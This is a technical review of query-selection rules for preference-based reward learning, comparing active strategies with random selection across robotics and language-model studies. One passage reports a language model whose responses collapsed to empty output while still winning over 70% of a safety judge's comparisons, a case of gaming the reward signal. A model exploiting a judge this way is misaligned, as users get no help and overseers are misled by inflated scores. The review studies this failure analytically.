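The net-value rule, which subtracts a cost from a gain, is a weighted sum with one negative weight. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a robot that compares the benefit of asking for a preference with that of asking for a demonstration. Each request's cost is in different units from its benefit, so the rule needs a scale factor $\beta$ to make the two comparable.

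### Gain per minute

A ratio removes the need for that scale factor. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, choose the type of question with the highest

$$R=\frac{\text{expected information gain}}{\text{expected cost}}.$$

In one study, a learner had to find out which words have positive connotations and which have negative ones. It could ask a person to label one word, to pick out and label the most positive or negative word in a list, or to rank a whole list and mark where the positive words end. The study measured the effort of picking and ranking by timing people recruited online, with usable data from 83 for picking and 63 for ranking. Picking from a list of $n$ words took about $4.01+0.63n$ seconds, and ranking the list took about $-0.32+4.41n$ seconds.

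In the learning experiments, simulated labellers drew their answers from existing human ratings. The last column shows the number of questions multiplied by the time each one takes.

| Question | Seconds per answer | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick and label one of four words | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

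Compared with labelling, ranking reduces the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%. It also takes slightly longer than picking, even though it needs far fewer questions, so a learner that counted questions instead of minutes would wrongly choose ranking over picking.

Choosing the best question also depends on accurate estimates of response times. With the measured times, ranking ten words gave the highest ratio of information to time. Among questions that asked labellers to pick from a list, three words gave the best ratio, because longer lists increased the time proportionally more than the information. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues changed the assumed response times, picking between two words became the best option overall.

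Using the ratio assumes that the labeller's time is the only scarce resource and that the learner always has more questions of similar value to ask. The ratio can overrate quick questions if the measured time leaves out the pause between them. In the four-candidate example, C beats A on usable gain per minute. If the labeller needs more than 12 seconds to load each new question and get used to it, A beats C, because C's shorter answering time no longer makes up for its lower gain. The ratio is also a poor fit when the learner can ask only a fixed number of questions before retraining, because the gain from each question then matters more than how quickly the labeller answers it.

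### Limits that no gain can offset

A hard constraint excludes a question that fails a requirement, however well it scores otherwise:

$$\max_q\;g(q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad o(q)\geq c,$$

where $g$ is the gain, $o$ is the on-policy score and $c$ is the lowest acceptable score. QPA imposes a limit of this kind by drawing its questions only from the latest few trajectories.

Constraints make sense for absolute requirements. A labeller with two minutes can't answer a ten-minute question, however informative the answer would be. *Beyond Labels* limited its lists to ten words because people can handle only so many at once. The ratio for rankings was still rising at ten words, so this limit determined the length.

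A limit on a gradual quality such as on-policy score is harder to justify. In the four-candidate example, a minimum of 0.5 leads to B, a minimum of 0.85 leads to C, and a minimum of 0.95 rules out every candidate. The limit excludes a question that falls just below it but doesn't penalise one just above it. Constraints are easy to explain and don't require the criteria to share common units, but the designer still has to choose the limit, which can be as arbitrary as a weight.

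### Successive filters in *DUO*

A filter passes part of the pool to the next filter. *DUO* uses three, which it applies to the store $B$ of past trajectories:

$$\xi_D\big(\xi_U(\xi_O(B))\big).$$

The innermost filter, $\xi_O$, comes first and favours on-policy trajectories. Then $\xi_U$ keeps uncertain questions, and $\xi_D$ removes questions that resemble one another.

For the first filter, DUO adds up the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to the actions in each trajectory $\tau$, and calls the total $O(\tau)$. It then samples trajectories with probability

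$$P(\tau)\propto\max\left(0,\frac{O(\tau)-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $O$ over the whole store. The learner samples a trajectory two standard deviations above the mean twice as often as one that is one standard deviation above it. It never samples a trajectory at or below the mean, so this soft preference includes a hard limit.

Unlike QPA, DUO can select an old trajectory if the current policy would still act in the same way. But its measure is based only on the likelihood of the actions, so it ignores how likely the policy is to reach those states. DUO also cuts random segments from the sampled trajectories and pairs them without checking how likely each segment is, so a trajectory that is typical overall can supply an atypical segment.

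The second filter uses three reward networks. It first discards every pair for which all three predict the same preferred segment. It then ranks the remaining pairs by the difference between the highest and lowest predictions and keeps those with the largest differences. This measure suits a small ensemble because it uses only the two extreme predictions.

Removing the pairs on which the networks agree can discard useful questions. If three networks predict 0.02, 0.02 and 0.35, they all favour the same segment, so DUO drops the pair, even though the answer has an expected gain of 0.15 bits. Yet DUO can keep a pair with predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, whose expected gain is only 0.08 bits. *PB²* reports that ensembles of reward models quickly lose their diversity during training. If the networks all come to share a mistake, the filter also removes the questions that would reveal it, and later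 filters cannot restore them.

The last filter calculates the difference in predicted reward between the two segments of each pair at every step, then uses k-means to group pairs with similar lists of differences. An automatic test sets the number of groups at the point after which adding more stops making them much tighter. The learner then sends the pair closest to the centre of each group to the labeller.

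Comparing predicted rewards keeps DUO from filling a batch with different kinds of equally bad behaviour, but it also separates some questions that are alike. If a robot falls at the tenth step in one clip and at the twentieth in another, the reward differences appear at different places in the lists, and k-means treats the two questions as dissimilar. Swapping the two segments in a question has the same effect because it reverses the sign of every difference.

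### How well *DUO* performed

The main experiments compared DUO, built on PEBBLE, with PEBBLE itself, SURF, RUNE, MRN and QPA. They covered seven simulated tasks, with five runs each and a simulated teacher that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward.

| Task | Query budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 200 | DUO finished highest |
| Cheetah, run | 200 | QPA finished slightly ahead |
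| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | DUO finished well ahead, close to an agent trained on the true reward |
| Sweep into a target | 10,000 | DUO finished well ahead |
| Open a drawer | 4,000 | DUO finished well ahead |
| Open a door | 4,000 or 5,000 | All methods finished about level, but DUO learned faster |
| Open a window | 400 | DUO finished well ahead |

The paper's figure shows a budget of 4,000 queries for opening a door, but according to the text, the other methods needed almost all of a budget of 5,000. DUO used about 2,760 queries, so it saved about 31% or 45% of the budget, depending on which number is correct.

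DUO also asked its questions over a longer period than the other methods. Its last filter often leaves fewer questions than a full batch, so the same budget lasts further into training. This could be an advantage, because later questions concern a more developed policy. DUO's designers tested this by giving the other methods a similar schedule on the quadruped task. All of them improved, but DUO still finished ahead. Part of its lead on that task therefore came from the timing of its questions, and the rest from its choice of questions or other differences between the methods.

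In the ablations, performance fell whenever one of the on-policy, uncertainty and diversity filters was removed, and the paper concludes that the three work better together. This is the most direct evidence that each filter contributes, though it doesn't show that these filters are the best way to measure the criteria. Doubling the batch size on the quadruped and sweeping tasks barely changed the final result, probably because the last filter adjusts how many questions reach the teacher.

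DUO also did better than nearly all the other methods with five kinds of imperfect simulated teacher. The exception was a teacher that sometimes gave wrong answers at random, where QPA did slightly better on the quadruped task. Results on the walker task were similar. QPA might have this small advantage because it doesn't use ensemble disagreement to choose questions, so wrong answers can't mislead it through that measure.

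In the user study, one person who already knew the task answered 150 questions for each of two methods, DUO and PEBBLE, to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. In ten tests of each trained robot, the one trained with DUO succeeded every time, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. Repeated tests of the same trained robot don't show how much the result would vary if someone trained it again. The study also didn't compare DUO with QPA, its closest rival on some of the simulated tasks.

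### The order of the filters

The order of the filters doesn't affect the result if each filter compares every question with a fixed limit. It does matter when a filter keeps the best of the questions that reach it. Suppose the first filter keeps two of the same four candidates and the second picks one. If the learner filters by on-policy score first, C and D remain, and it picks C for its higher gain. If it filters by gain first, A and B remain, and it picks B for its higher on-policy score.

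The first filter has the most influence because it limits what the later ones can choose from. DUO puts the on-policy filter first, which fits the argument that a precise answer about behaviour the policy has abandoned has little value. This order also saves computation, because only pairs from the sampled trajectories go through the reward networks and only the uncertain ones go through k-means.

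If diversity is the last filter and the 50 most uncertain questions are all about the same kind of fall, the filter can reduce them to a few but can't add questions about anything else. Grouping the questions first and then taking the most uncertain one from each group would cover a wider range of topics, although some groups might contain no questions with high uncertainty.

Filters also discard information about how strongly a question passed. DUO's last filter chooses pairs only by their distance to the centre of their group, so a pair on which the networks differ by 0.8 has no advantage over one on which they differ by 0.4. The learner could instead choose the most uncertain pair in each group, much as successive elimination keeps the higher-scoring of two similar questions.

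With language models, some criteria apply before there is a pair of responses to judge. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes one score for prompts, based on how unpredictable the model's responses are, and another for pairs, based on how certain the model is about which response is better. A learner could filter prompts by the first score and then pairs by the second. But the prompt score adds up log-probabilities over every token, so it tends to be higher for prompts that call for long answers, which take people the longest to judge.

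### Portfolios of rules

A learner can also keep the criteria separate and divide the questions among them, as ReQueST does with its four scores. A fixed division like this needs no common scale, and a bad criterion can waste only its own share of the questions. However, the bad criterion keeps that share throughout training.

A learned portfolio changes the shares as results come in. Brochu, Hoffman and de Freitas (2010), in *Portfolio Allocation for Bayesian Optimization*, developed one for a related problem, which is to find the highest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate. An example is a robot's walking speed under different settings. Their method, GP-Hedge, repeats four steps:

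1. Each rule nominates a point to try.
2. The learner picks one nominee at random, giving rule $j$ the probability
$$p_j=\frac{e^{\eta G_j}}{\sum_i e^{\eta G_i}},$$
where $G_j$ is the rule's total credit so far and $\eta$ controls how strongly credit counts.
3. The learner evaluates the function at that point and updates its model of the function.
4. Every rule receives credit equal to the value that the updated model predicts at its nominee, whether or not the learner tried it.

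If three rules have credits of 2, 1 and 0, and $\eta=1$, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. These probabilities depend heavily on the scale of the credits. If the credits were ten times larger, the first rule would have a probability of more than 99.99%. *No-PASt-BO* (2019) proposes a normalised version of the method.

Brochu and colleagues tested portfolios of three and nine rules on standard mathematical functions, with 25 runs each. The nine-rule portfolio was almost always the best method, even though six of its rules were versions of the other three with settings that worked less well on their own. The extra variety seems to have helped it explore in the early rounds. A portfolio that chose among the rules with equal probability also did well on the easier functions but fell behind on the hardest.

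On functions with 40 dimensions, one of the usually reliable rules, which scored each point by its predicted value plus a multiple of its uncertainty, did badly. With only a few hundred evaluations in such a large space, nearly every point was highly uncertain, so the rule kept exploring. The portfolio could switch to other rules. This ability is the main attraction of a learned portfolio, since a designer often can't predict which rule will fail.

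Over $T$ rounds, the credit a portfolio loses compared with its best single rule is guaranteed to grow no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. *Simple Extensions of Single-Objective Acquisition Functions and Hedge Strategies* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the choice of rule, not progress on the underlying problem. The comparison also uses the points each rule nominated given the data the portfolio had collected. If the learner had followed the best rule from the start, both the data and the nominations would have been different. Brochu and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't guarantee that the method finds the highest point.

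Learning to choose between rules for querying people is harder, because it is less clear how to score the rules. In Bayesian optimisation, a high predicted value is the goal. Scoring query rules by the predicted reward of the compared behaviours would favour rules that pick good behaviour, even if the answers were uninformative. If rules were scored by how much they reduced disagreement in the ensemble, a rule could score well by making all the networks agree on the same wrong prediction. Improvement in the policy is a better measure, but it appears only after further training, and by then many questions from several rules have contributed to it.

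GP-Hedge can also give credit to rules whose nominees it didn't try, because its model predicts their value. But a learner can't observe how much the policy would have improved after a question that nobody answered. Brochu and colleagues mention an alternative, Exp3, which gives credit only to the chosen rule, equal to the reward divided by the probability of choosing that rule. If the learner picks a rule that had a 10% chance and the reward is 0.5, the rule's credit is 5. These credits are right on average but vary widely, so the learner needs many rounds to tell the rules apart. Melo and colleagues ran 75 rounds of 320 labels each, so a portfolio that chose one rule per round would have only 75 chances to learn.

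### Changing the balance during training

The best balance between the criteria can change as the learner improves. When Cercola and colleagues increased the number of labels, the best weight on strong rivals rose from 0.5 to 1. They suggest that exploration helps less once the reward model is more accurate. This is plausible, and it fits Dwaracherla and colleagues' finding that a pure uncertainty rule started well and later fell behind. But the result is weak evidence for any particular schedule, because there was a near-tie with 1,400 labels and there were only single runs with 3,500.

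The balance between criteria can shift even when the weight is fixed. In Melo and colleagues' BAL-PM, the bonus for new prompts loses influence as new prompts run out, so the reward model's uncertainty counts for more just as the estimates of that uncertainty improve.

The standardised sum of Cercola and colleagues keeps uncertainty's influence from falling as the variances shrink. Suppose the candidates' variances range from 0.1 to 0.2 early in training and from 0.001 to 0.002 later. Standardising rescales both ranges to the same width, so uncertainty counts as much later, when little of it is left, as it did early on. To reduce that influence, the designer has to change $\alpha$. Cercola and colleagues leave an adaptive balance to future work.

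A learned portfolio can shift the balance between criteria without a schedule, but it may do so slowly because it adds up credit from the first round. If one rule receives 0.1 more credit than another in each of 50 rounds and $\eta=1$, its probability reaches 99.3%. If the second rule then becomes better by the same amount, the two probabilities take another 50 rounds to become equal.

Planned schedules don't have a strong record either. An early proposal in Bayesian optimisation was to start with a high exploration setting and lower it towards zero. Brochu and colleagues report that a later study found this did no better than a constant setting on a range of test functions.

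## Whether the criteria beat random selection

A selection rule is worth the work of designing and tuning its schedules, weights and filters only if it beats random selection. Random selection needs none of these and takes almost no computation. Its questions also represent the whole candidate pool, so it can't overlook a kind of behaviour because the reward model is wrongly confident about it.

Random selection is harder to beat with some pools than with others. QPA picks at random from only the agent's latest behaviour, and it did better than methods that ranked a larger pool by disagreement.

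### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair test changes only the selection rule and keeps the number of labels, the candidate pool, the training method and the total computation the same.

To compare selection rules at equal numbers of labels, the experimenter has to decide whether to count questions asked or usable answers. Suppose people skip half of the questions that an uncertainty rule picks and a tenth of the random ones. Collecting 100 answers then takes 200 questions under the uncertainty rule and about 111 under random selection, and a comparison at 100 answers each does not show the difference.

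The pool matters because a rule that searches the whole replay buffer and a baseline that draws from the newest clips differ in both the clips available and how they choose among them. Training matters because active methods often use an ensemble, and averaging several reward models can improve predictions regardless of which questions they learned from.

Comparisons most often leave out computation. If an active rule takes twice as long as random selection, that extra time could have gone to training the baseline for longer or to collecting more labels for it from an AI judge. How much this matters depends on the price of a label. Christiano and colleagues put the computing for one Atari run at about $25 and the labour for 5,000 answers at about $36, at the US minimum wage. A rule that halved the number of answers would have saved $18 in labour, so it would have saved money overall only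 if it increased computing by less than 72%.

Comparing a selection rule with random selection at a single number of labels can also mislead. Active selection is meant to reach a given level of performance with fewer labels. If performance has levelled off under both methods by the time of the test, the rule looks no better than random selection, even if it reached that level with half as many labels.

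### The early record in simulated control

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared their full method, which picked questions by the variance in an ensemble's predictions, with two versions that picked questions at random. One kept the ensemble, which separates the effect of the questions from the effect of averaging, and the other trained only one reward model. They used five runs per robotics task, with 700 simulated labels each, and three runs per Atari game, with 5,500 each. On some tasks, picking by variance made performance worse. They called the variance rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to score questions by the expected value of the information.

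*PEBBLE* (2021) compared random selection with ensemble disagreement and predictive entropy, using ten runs per rule. Both uncertainty rules beat random selection at teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk. On two simpler tasks, the walker and the cheetah, they did no better than random selection. The paper notes that Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had observed a similar result in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

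Entropy did as well as disagreement, but the test hardly exposed entropy's main weakness, which is that it doesn't distinguish useful questions from ones that people would answer at random. The teacher was a program that always preferred the segment with the higher reward, so it never answered at random.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on the four-legged robot for their benchmark, B-Pref, again with ten runs per rule, and added two kinds of rule. Coverage rules choose a batch so that every candidate pair is close to a chosen one. Hybrid rules shortlist uncertain pairs and then spread the batch over the shortlist. The rules based only on uncertainty did best, while the coverage rules did no better than random selection and took longer.

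They also tried a teacher that called two segments equal when their rewards were close. The uncertainty rules got more ties than the others but still produced better policies. Evidently, either the reward model learned something from the ties or the remaining answers were good enough to make up for them. Asking more of the questions early, or more of them late, made little difference on most tasks.

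The favourable results in both papers come from one task, walking on four legs. It is the hardest of their locomotion tasks, so uncertainty rules may help more when there is more to learn, but one task is weak evidence for that.

### Online training of language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports the most direct test on language models. Oh and colleagues trained four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on three kinds of task: avoiding harm, being helpful and following general instructions. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses from 10,000 examples. It was then trained for 625 steps with online DPO, in which the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a rule picks pairs of responses, and an AI judge labels them.

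The judges were DeBERTa, a small reward model that is easy to fool; Skywork, a stronger reward model; Beaver, which focuses on safety; and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The active rule first kept the prompts for which the model's responses were most unpredictable, then chose the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model itself.

The researchers ran both rules three times for each combination of task, judge and model. They measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. They also measured capability as the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, including each rule's largest advantages over the other.

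| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, active (%) | Capability, random (points) | Capability, active (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9 ± 32.3 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 ± 38.7 | 96.5 ± 0.3 | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
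| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 ± 2.7 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | −1.56 ± 4.68 | −0.36 ± 0.23 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0 ± 3.1 | 56.0 ± 10.5 | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

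Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. In the three tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model, active selection left the model about where it started, with win rates of 49% to 52%, while random selection raised them to between 53% and 58%.

Several of the very large standard deviations come from runs in which the model collapsed. In one, Gemma-2B was trained with Beaver as the judge, and its responses got steadily shorter. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Beaver is a safety judge, and it may have favoured empty responses because they can't do any harm. Win rate is a poor measure of progress when a model can raise it by giving empty responses.

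Active selection performed best relative to random selection where collapses were common. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost an average of about 10 points of capability with Beaver and 12 with DeBERTa under random selection, but almost none under active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help prevent occasional collapses in fragile models, but not reduce the number of labels needed.

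Even this is uncertain. On the instruction task, Gemma-2B lost as much capability with active selection as with random selection, and Llama-3.2-3B collapsed under active selection with the DeBERTa judge. Across all 27 combinations, average capability fell by more than nine points in six cases with random selection and in three with active selection. The standard deviations suggest that each case typically reflects one bad run out of three. That would mean about six collapses in 81 runs with random selection and three in 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be chance.

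The active rule also took 20.2 times as long as random selection. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds instead of 9, so 100 cycles would take five hours instead of 15 minutes. The delay matters less than this ratio suggests if people provide the labels. At $4 an hour for a GPU, the extra 172 seconds per cycle cost 19 cents, much less than the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for one human label. This rule saved no human labels, but a rule that saved even one per cycle would pay for its own computation.

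The study tested one active rule, which represents uncertainty sampling poorly. A language model's responses can be unpredictable even when there is little doubt about their rewards. The rule doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty about the reward or keep the chosen pairs diverse. The results are strong evidence against this rule at one labelling budget, for models of up to 7 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence against information gain or BAL-PM.

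### Gains from a different objective

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun report that a different kind of uncertainty rule does beat random selection. They argue that a learner should ask about a pair of responses only if uncertainty in the estimated reward gap leaves open which response is better.

Suppose the estimated gap is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.4 for another. The gap in the 2.0 pair is much more uncertain, but it is certainly positive, so the learner already knows which response people prefer. The other gap could have either sign. Their greedy rule scores each pair by

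$$D-|\hat g|,$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimated gap and $D$ is the margin of uncertainty around it. The pairs score −0.5 and 0.3, so the learner asks about the near-tie.

The saving can be large in theory. Suppose $d$ pairs share no features, so an answer about one gives no information about the others. One pair has a small true gap $\varepsilon$, and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that reduces the widest uncertainty spreads its questions almost evenly and needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them to get every preference right. The greedy rule stops asking about each easy pair once it is settled, and needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 questions for the first rule and 200 for the greedy rule, leaving out constants and logarithms. Random selection also spreads its questions evenly, so it should need about as many as the first rule.

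A more elaborate algorithm in the same paper comes with a guarantee that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. Let $z$ be the feature difference of a pair, $\theta^*$ the true reward weights, and $\lambda$ the share of questions that goes to each pair. The main term in the number of labels is

$$\rho^*=\min_\lambda\max_z\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{|z^\top\theta^*|^2}.$$

The numerator is the remaining variance in the estimated gap, scaled for the number of questions, and the denominator is the squared true gap. A worst-case guarantee is the same for a set of obvious comparisons as for a set of near-ties. Zhao and Jun also prove that no reliable method can do much better than $\rho^*$ when all the true gaps are moderate. The constant in this bound is about 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2, and about 19 if gaps go up to 5.

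The guarantee requires too many questions to be practical, however. The algorithm starts with a warm-up phase that, by the formula for its length, takes at least four million questions for 100 pairs with 15 features and 95% confidence. In their test of that size, Zhao and Jun used a practical version with 75 warm-up labels. The guaranteed version also has to ask all its main questions a second time, because the confidence bound is valid only if earlier answers didn't influence the choice of questions.

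A test of the greedy rule used human comparisons that Anthropic had already collected. A frozen 2-billion-parameter model turned the text into features, and the learner trained only a linear reward model on them, requesting 50 labels at a time. Over 50 random splits of the data, reward models trained with the greedy rule consistently predicted preferences better than those trained with random selection or any of four active rules. Of those four, D-optimal design started well and then stopped improving, while the rule that asks about comparisons with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and caught up.

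In a more demanding test, the researchers used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, then scored the choices with two larger reward models. The greedy rule beat every alternative at all three labelling budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. The researchers report each lead as a percentage of the alternative's gain over choosing a response at random. If a random response scores 1.0, the alternative's choice 1.2 and the greedy rule's choice 1.22, the reported improvement is 10%, so a small difference in quality can look large.

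In the synthetic test of the more elaborate algorithm, a crude uncertainty rule, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, did much worse than random selection. Of the 100 pairs, 60 had large gaps, and the other 40 had small gaps and closely related features. The rule concentrated on those 40. But the test used 10,000 to 20,000 labels, or 100 to 200 per pair, far more than anyone would collect from people.

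Getting every preference right is also a questionable goal. When the true gap between two responses is 0.1, the labeller picks the better one only 52.5% of the time, so identifying it reliably takes many answers and brings little benefit. A rule that selects near-ties therefore conflicts with query simplicity, and often with decision relevance too.

### Better uncertainty estimates

If poor uncertainty estimates were limiting active selection, better estimates should increase its advantage over random selection. Zhou and Biyik provide a good test because they tried five ways of estimating uncertainty, each with both active and random questions. They used 12 simulated control tasks, with 12 runs each. Every learner began with eight labels and asked 60 more questions, selected from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A noisy program answered the questions and got roughly 5% to 15% of the labels wrong.

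The table shows how much information-gain selection improved on random selection. The measure is the area under the learning curve for predicting preferences on new pairs, so it reflects how fast the model learns as well as how good the final model is.

| Way of estimating uncertainty | Gain from active questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Their subspace method, Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
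| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the fitted parameters) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling only the last layer's parameters | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

Active selection clearly helped the ensemble, helped two other methods less, and made almost no difference to the new method. With active questions, the new method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. By subtraction, it would still score about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with active questions if it used random ones. Changing how the reward model learned from its labels helped more than choosing the questions well.

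When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or predictive entropy, their method no longer did better with active questions than with random ones. Information gain was the only acquisition function with which all five methods did at least about as well as with random questions.

They then used the reward models to train policies from fixed recordings. The policies all performed about equally well, even though some reward models predicted preferences more accurately than others. With real labels from crowdworkers, no method's active version beat its random version, even at predicting preferences. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a single reward function can't represent.

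Active selection added little time in this study. The new method took 12.1 minutes with active questions and 9.9 with random ones, an increase of 22%. The twentyfold slowdown in *Random Is Hard to Beat* came from generating and scoring many long responses with a language model, which active selection does not always require.

### Why ranking often fails to help

Oh and colleagues think random selection did well because a modern language model already supplies a rich pool of candidates. Selection can beat random choice only if some candidates are more informative than others. If the average question yields 0.10 bits and the best tenth yield 0.12, a perfect ranking needs 17% fewer labels than random selection. If the best tenth yield 0.50 bits instead, it needs 80% fewer. This fits the evidence that IDRL succeeded in the corridor tasks and the gap-seeking rules succeeded in *ActiveUltraFeedback*,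 since both chose from pools with large differences between the candidates.

But a rich pool would only explain a tie, and on harmlessness with the GPT-5-mini judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85% with random pairs and only 66% with selected ones, so the selection must have done some damage. One possible cause is how the rule interacts with DPO, which makes larger updates the worse the model's implied preference fits the label. For an implied gap of 3, the weight on the update is 0.05 if the judge agrees with the model and 0.95 if it disagrees. For a gap of 0, it is 0.5 either way. Choosing the widest implied gaps therefore mostly selects pairs with tiny updates, unless the judge often disagrees with the model. At the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical, every implied gap is zero and this stage of the rule can't rank the pairs.

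Wide gaps helped in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, but a separate ensemble predicted them and the responses came from other models. The same broad criterion can help or harm depending on what estimates it and which responses are available.

Poor uncertainty estimates do not seem to explain every failure to beat random selection. On the task where Zhou and Biyik compared five methods' predicted probabilities with how often the predictions were right, their own method's probabilities matched most closely. Yet across tasks, their method gained almost nothing from active questions. It may have learned so quickly from random ones that it had little room to improve. Weak estimates remain a plausible cause of the failures in 2017, when the ensembles had three members and the score was simple variance.

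Most of these studies could have missed a true advantage of two or three percentage points because they had few runs. If win rates vary by three points between runs, detecting a true difference of three points with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per rule. Oh and colleagues had three, and Christiano and colleagues had three or five. Small samples can't explain the large losses with GPT-5 judges, where the runs agreed closely.

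The choice of test data can also favour random selection. Test pairs drawn at random from the pool resemble a random sample of that pool more closely than they resemble the unusual pairs an active learner selects. A study that measures only average accuracy on random pairs could miss an improvement in the policy like IDRL's, or report a gain in accuracy that doesn't improve the policy.

### What simulated teachers can test

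Most of these comparisons used a program or an AI model as the labeller. A program that always prefers the higher reward correctly answers even the hardest question in the pool, immediately and for free. This favours rules that seek out difficult pairs. People do less well on such pairs. Mu and colleagues got about a third of their own answers wrong.

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref partly to address this problem. Their simulated teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a constant $\beta$ for its consistency, but it weights the reward $r_t$ at each step of an $H$-step segment when it adds up the total:

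$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t.$$

With a $\gamma$ below 1, the teacher gives more weight to the end of the clip. It can discard the question or declare a tie instead of choosing, and if it does choose, it can flip its answer by mistake. The benchmark changes one setting at a time.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None of the flaws | Always picks the higher reward |
| Stochastic | $\beta=1$ | Errs more often when the rewards are close |
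| Mistake | 10% of answers flipped | Errs equally often on easy and hard questions |
| Skip | Minimum total reward | Discards a pair if both segments are bad |
| Equal | Minimum reward gap | Calls close pairs equal |
| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

With $\gamma=0.9$, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about two thirds of the total weight. The threshold for a tie changes as the agent learns. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, sets it to a tenth of the reward the current policy earns in an average segment. If an agent earns 400 over 1,000 steps, it averages 20 per 50-step segment, so the teacher calls any gap below 2 a tie. When the agent's total rises to 800, the threshold doubles to 4.

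The type of flaw made a large difference. PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method worked fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with the two that gave wrong answers. On the four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, which may have given the reward model misleadingly definite labels because it had to choose between segments that were nearly equal or equally bad.

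These teachers are a clear improvement on a perfect one, but they still leave out most of what makes a question hard for a person. Their errors either depend on the rewards or are unrelated to the question, so two clips that look alike cause no extra errors if their rewards differ. The thousandth answer is as reliable as the first, and switching between topics doesn't cause mistakes. Every answer is instant, so a rule that picks ten-minute questions appears to take no longer than one that picks ten-second questions. The teachers also have no shared bias, such as a preference for confident falsehoods, and their goals don't differ.

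Labels from real people can train an agent worse or better than labels from a program. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. They suggest that contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at uneven rates, which bunched too many labels into short stretches of training. On a task with a four-legged robot "ant", human labels worked better than simulated ones because people followed instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent learned more from their labels than from the game's own score.

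A more realistic simulated teacher would count the time spent on each answer against the learner, and its chance of error would depend on the length of the clips, how similar they look and how many questions came before. Researchers could fit those relationships to recorded human answers, much as Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured how long people take to rank words. The teacher would still represent only the difficulties its designers thought to measure, so a selection rule that did well with it would still need to be tested against random selection with human labellers.
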